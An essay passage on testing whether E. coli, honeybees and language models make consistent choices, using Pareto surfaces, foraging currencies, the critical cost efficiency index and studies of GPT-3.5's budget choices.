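The *E. coli* in these experiments were slightly below the Pareto surface. The gap might be waste, or the cells might be getting something that the three objectives leave out. An observer can always explain away apparent waste by adding another good, as we saw with the derivation of prices. Schuetz and colleagues added one, but they also tested whether it predicted anything new.

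They propose that cells give up a little efficiency to adapt more quickly when conditions change. They calculated how much a cell would have to alter its fluxes to move from one of five environments to another. Cells slightly below the surface, where the real cells were, would need significantly smaller changes than cells exactly on it.

The test used bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations with a food supply that alternated between glucose and acetate. The population had split into two types. One grew slowly on glucose but switched quickly to acetate, and the other grew quickly on glucose but switched slowly. If readiness for change matters, the quick switchers should have similar fluxes on the two foods. Measurements on 15 randomly selected clones confirmed this. The quick switchers needed smaller flux changes than their ancestor to move between glucose and acetate, and the slow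 switchers needed larger ones. The two types did not differ significantly for environments that hadn't been part of the experiment.

This is a good way to add a resource to a model, because the measurements could have shown the opposite, but it doesn't measure how much growth is given up for readiness. Both types exist in one population, which suggests that more than one trade-off can survive in the same alternating environment.

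It is also unclear what made the trade, since no cell in the experiment decided to grow more slowly in return for switching quickly, and the difference arose over many generations of selection. *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues, 2012) similarly uses Pareto surfaces to study how trade-offs between tasks limit the range of traits in nature. In such studies, being close to the surface is evidence about what selection favors. To use it as evidence of a single bacterium's preferences, an observer would also have to show that the bacterium could have done something else.

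### Whether a honeybee is short of time or energy

Biologists who study how animals find food ask a question similar to the measuring-stick problem, which they call the currency question. They calculate what an animal would do if it were maximizing one quantity or another, and compare each prediction with the animal's actual behaviour.

Honeybees often leave a source that still has plenty of nectar before they have filled their crop, the pouch that holds the nectar they carry home. *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop* (Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston, 1985) showed that this doesn't maximize the net rate at which a bee collects energy from the source. The paper's models predict partly filled crops when they include the energy a bee uses to carry the nectar. *Central-place foraging in honey bees* (Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel, 1986) distinguishes two currencies,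 the rate of gain (net energy gained per unit of time) and efficiency (energy gained per unit of energy spent). The bees' loads were consistent with maximizing efficiency, and differed significantly from the loads that would maximize the rate.

To see how the two can conflict, suppose a bee can return with half a load or a full one:

| Load | Energy gained | Energy spent | Time | Net gain per second | Gain per joule spent |
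|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50 J | 2 J | 100 s | 0.48 J | 25 J |
| Full | 100 J | 5 J | 150 s | 0.63 J | 20 J |

The full load takes more than twice as much energy as the half load because each drop makes the bee heavier for the rest of the trip. The bee gains more energy per unit of time with the full load, but more per unit of energy spent with the half load.

Whether the bee does better with half loads or full loads depends on what it runs out of first. If it has 30,000 seconds to forage, it can make 300 trips with half loads, for a net gain of 14,400 joules, or 200 trips with full loads, for 19,000 joules. If it can spend only 1,000 joules before it wears out, it can make 500 trips with half loads, for a net gain of 24,000 joules, or 200 trips with full loads, for 19,000 joules.

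An observer who sees a bee return with half loads could conclude that energy is scarcer for it than time, assuming the bee isn't wasteful. An observer who had already decided that time was the measuring stick would conclude from the same trips that the bee was wasting time. Deciding which observer is right requires separate evidence about what limits the bee.

Some later evidence weakens the case for efficiency. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight of nectar in their crops used energy faster when the source gave nectar faster. Bees at poor sources didn't use more energy as their crops filled. The paper suggests that a bee's energy use is affected by its motivation, which depends on how good the source is, and isn't determined by the weight it carries. If so, there is less support for explaining partly filled crops by the energy needed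 to carry nectar. The bees may still be consistent, but the observer would have the wrong figures for their energy use.

According to Higginson and Gilbert (2004), more recent work on foraging bees has usually assumed that evolution maximizes efficiency, though researchers typically regard the rate of gain as important too. Replacing a currency that didn't fit isn't a problem in itself. But researchers chose efficiency partly because it fitted the bees' loads, so those loads are weak evidence for it, and it needs to be tested by predicting something else.

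The individual bee, like the ant that dies defending its nest, may be the wrong agent to test. Schmid-Hempel, Winston and Ydenberg (1993), in *Foraging of Individual Workers in Relation to Colony State*, argue that a worker's foraging should fit the state of its colony, because the colony's members survive and reproduce together. A hive that is about to starve might do best if its workers collect food as fast as possible, even if this wears them out sooner. A worker that switched from half loads to full ones for this reason would look inconsistent if the bee were treated as the agent, but not if the hive were.

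### Language models with imaginary money

Researchers have given language models many of the same tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews this work and proposes using the tests more systematically, both to evaluate models and to train them. A program would generate choice problems, give them to the model, and measure how inconsistent the answers are. Nobody would have to supply correct answers, because the tests only compare the model's answers with each other.

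The usual score for the consistency of choices from budgets is the critical cost efficiency index. We shrink every budget to the same fraction of its size when working out what the chooser could have afforded, and the index is the largest fraction that produces no contradiction. The shopper who bought too many oranges on Monday scores 7/8, because the basket she rejected cost $7 of her $8 budget. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

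In an early 2023 study, which Andrews describes, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average scores were above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than those of people in comparable experiments. But each problem involved only two goods, and the study used relatively few budgets. A model that always divided its budget equally would have scored 1.

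Later studies found more failures. In 2025, Wen found that assigning a model a role, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", made its choices considerably less consistent with GARP. That year, Chadwick and colleagues also built money pumps and Dutch books that exploited models' inconsistent preferences and probabilities. In 2026, Tak and colleagues reported that models often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, but much less often when they reason longer before answering.

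It is still unclear whether larger models are developing stable preferences. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly behave as if they maximize expected utility, but in 2026 Ajayi and colleagues still found substantial inconsistency. Andrews knows of no study that has applied the strictest proposed test, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's choices under uncertainty.

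The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that any system that works by predicting the next word will be inconsistent. He reasons that the most likely description of an action is not the same as the action with the highest expected value, so such a system will always be open to money pumps. His argument is more convincing for a model that only imitates text than for one trained with rewards for good choices, because that training can make the description of a good choice the most likely one. Training probably can't do this for every prompt, but a person wouldn't be consistent across every possible question either.

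These tests also require someone to decide what counts as one agent. Andrews would test a model within one fixed role at a time, since it isn't clear that a model playing a forecaster and the same model playing a shopper should agree. But he would count it as a real violation if a model answered the same problem differently when the wording changed. Both decisions seem sensible, though neither follows from the theorems.

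The money in these experiments is usually just a number in the prompt. When GPT-3.5 "spends" $100 on food, it gets no food and can do exactly as much afterwards as before, yet its choices still scored above 0.997 for consistency. A high score can therefore show that choices are consistent relative to a chosen measuring stick, but not that the measuring stick was the right one, since the money here wasn't a resource for the model.

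A limit on computing would be closer to a real resource. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) for several problems and must stop when they run out. Tokens it doesn't use on one problem are available for the next. If it uses 2,000 extra tokens to gain a point on one problem but doesn't use 500 to gain a point on another, it could have got the same score with fewer tokens. This would be evidence of waste if the model could predict roughly how many tokens each point would take and was trying to score points.
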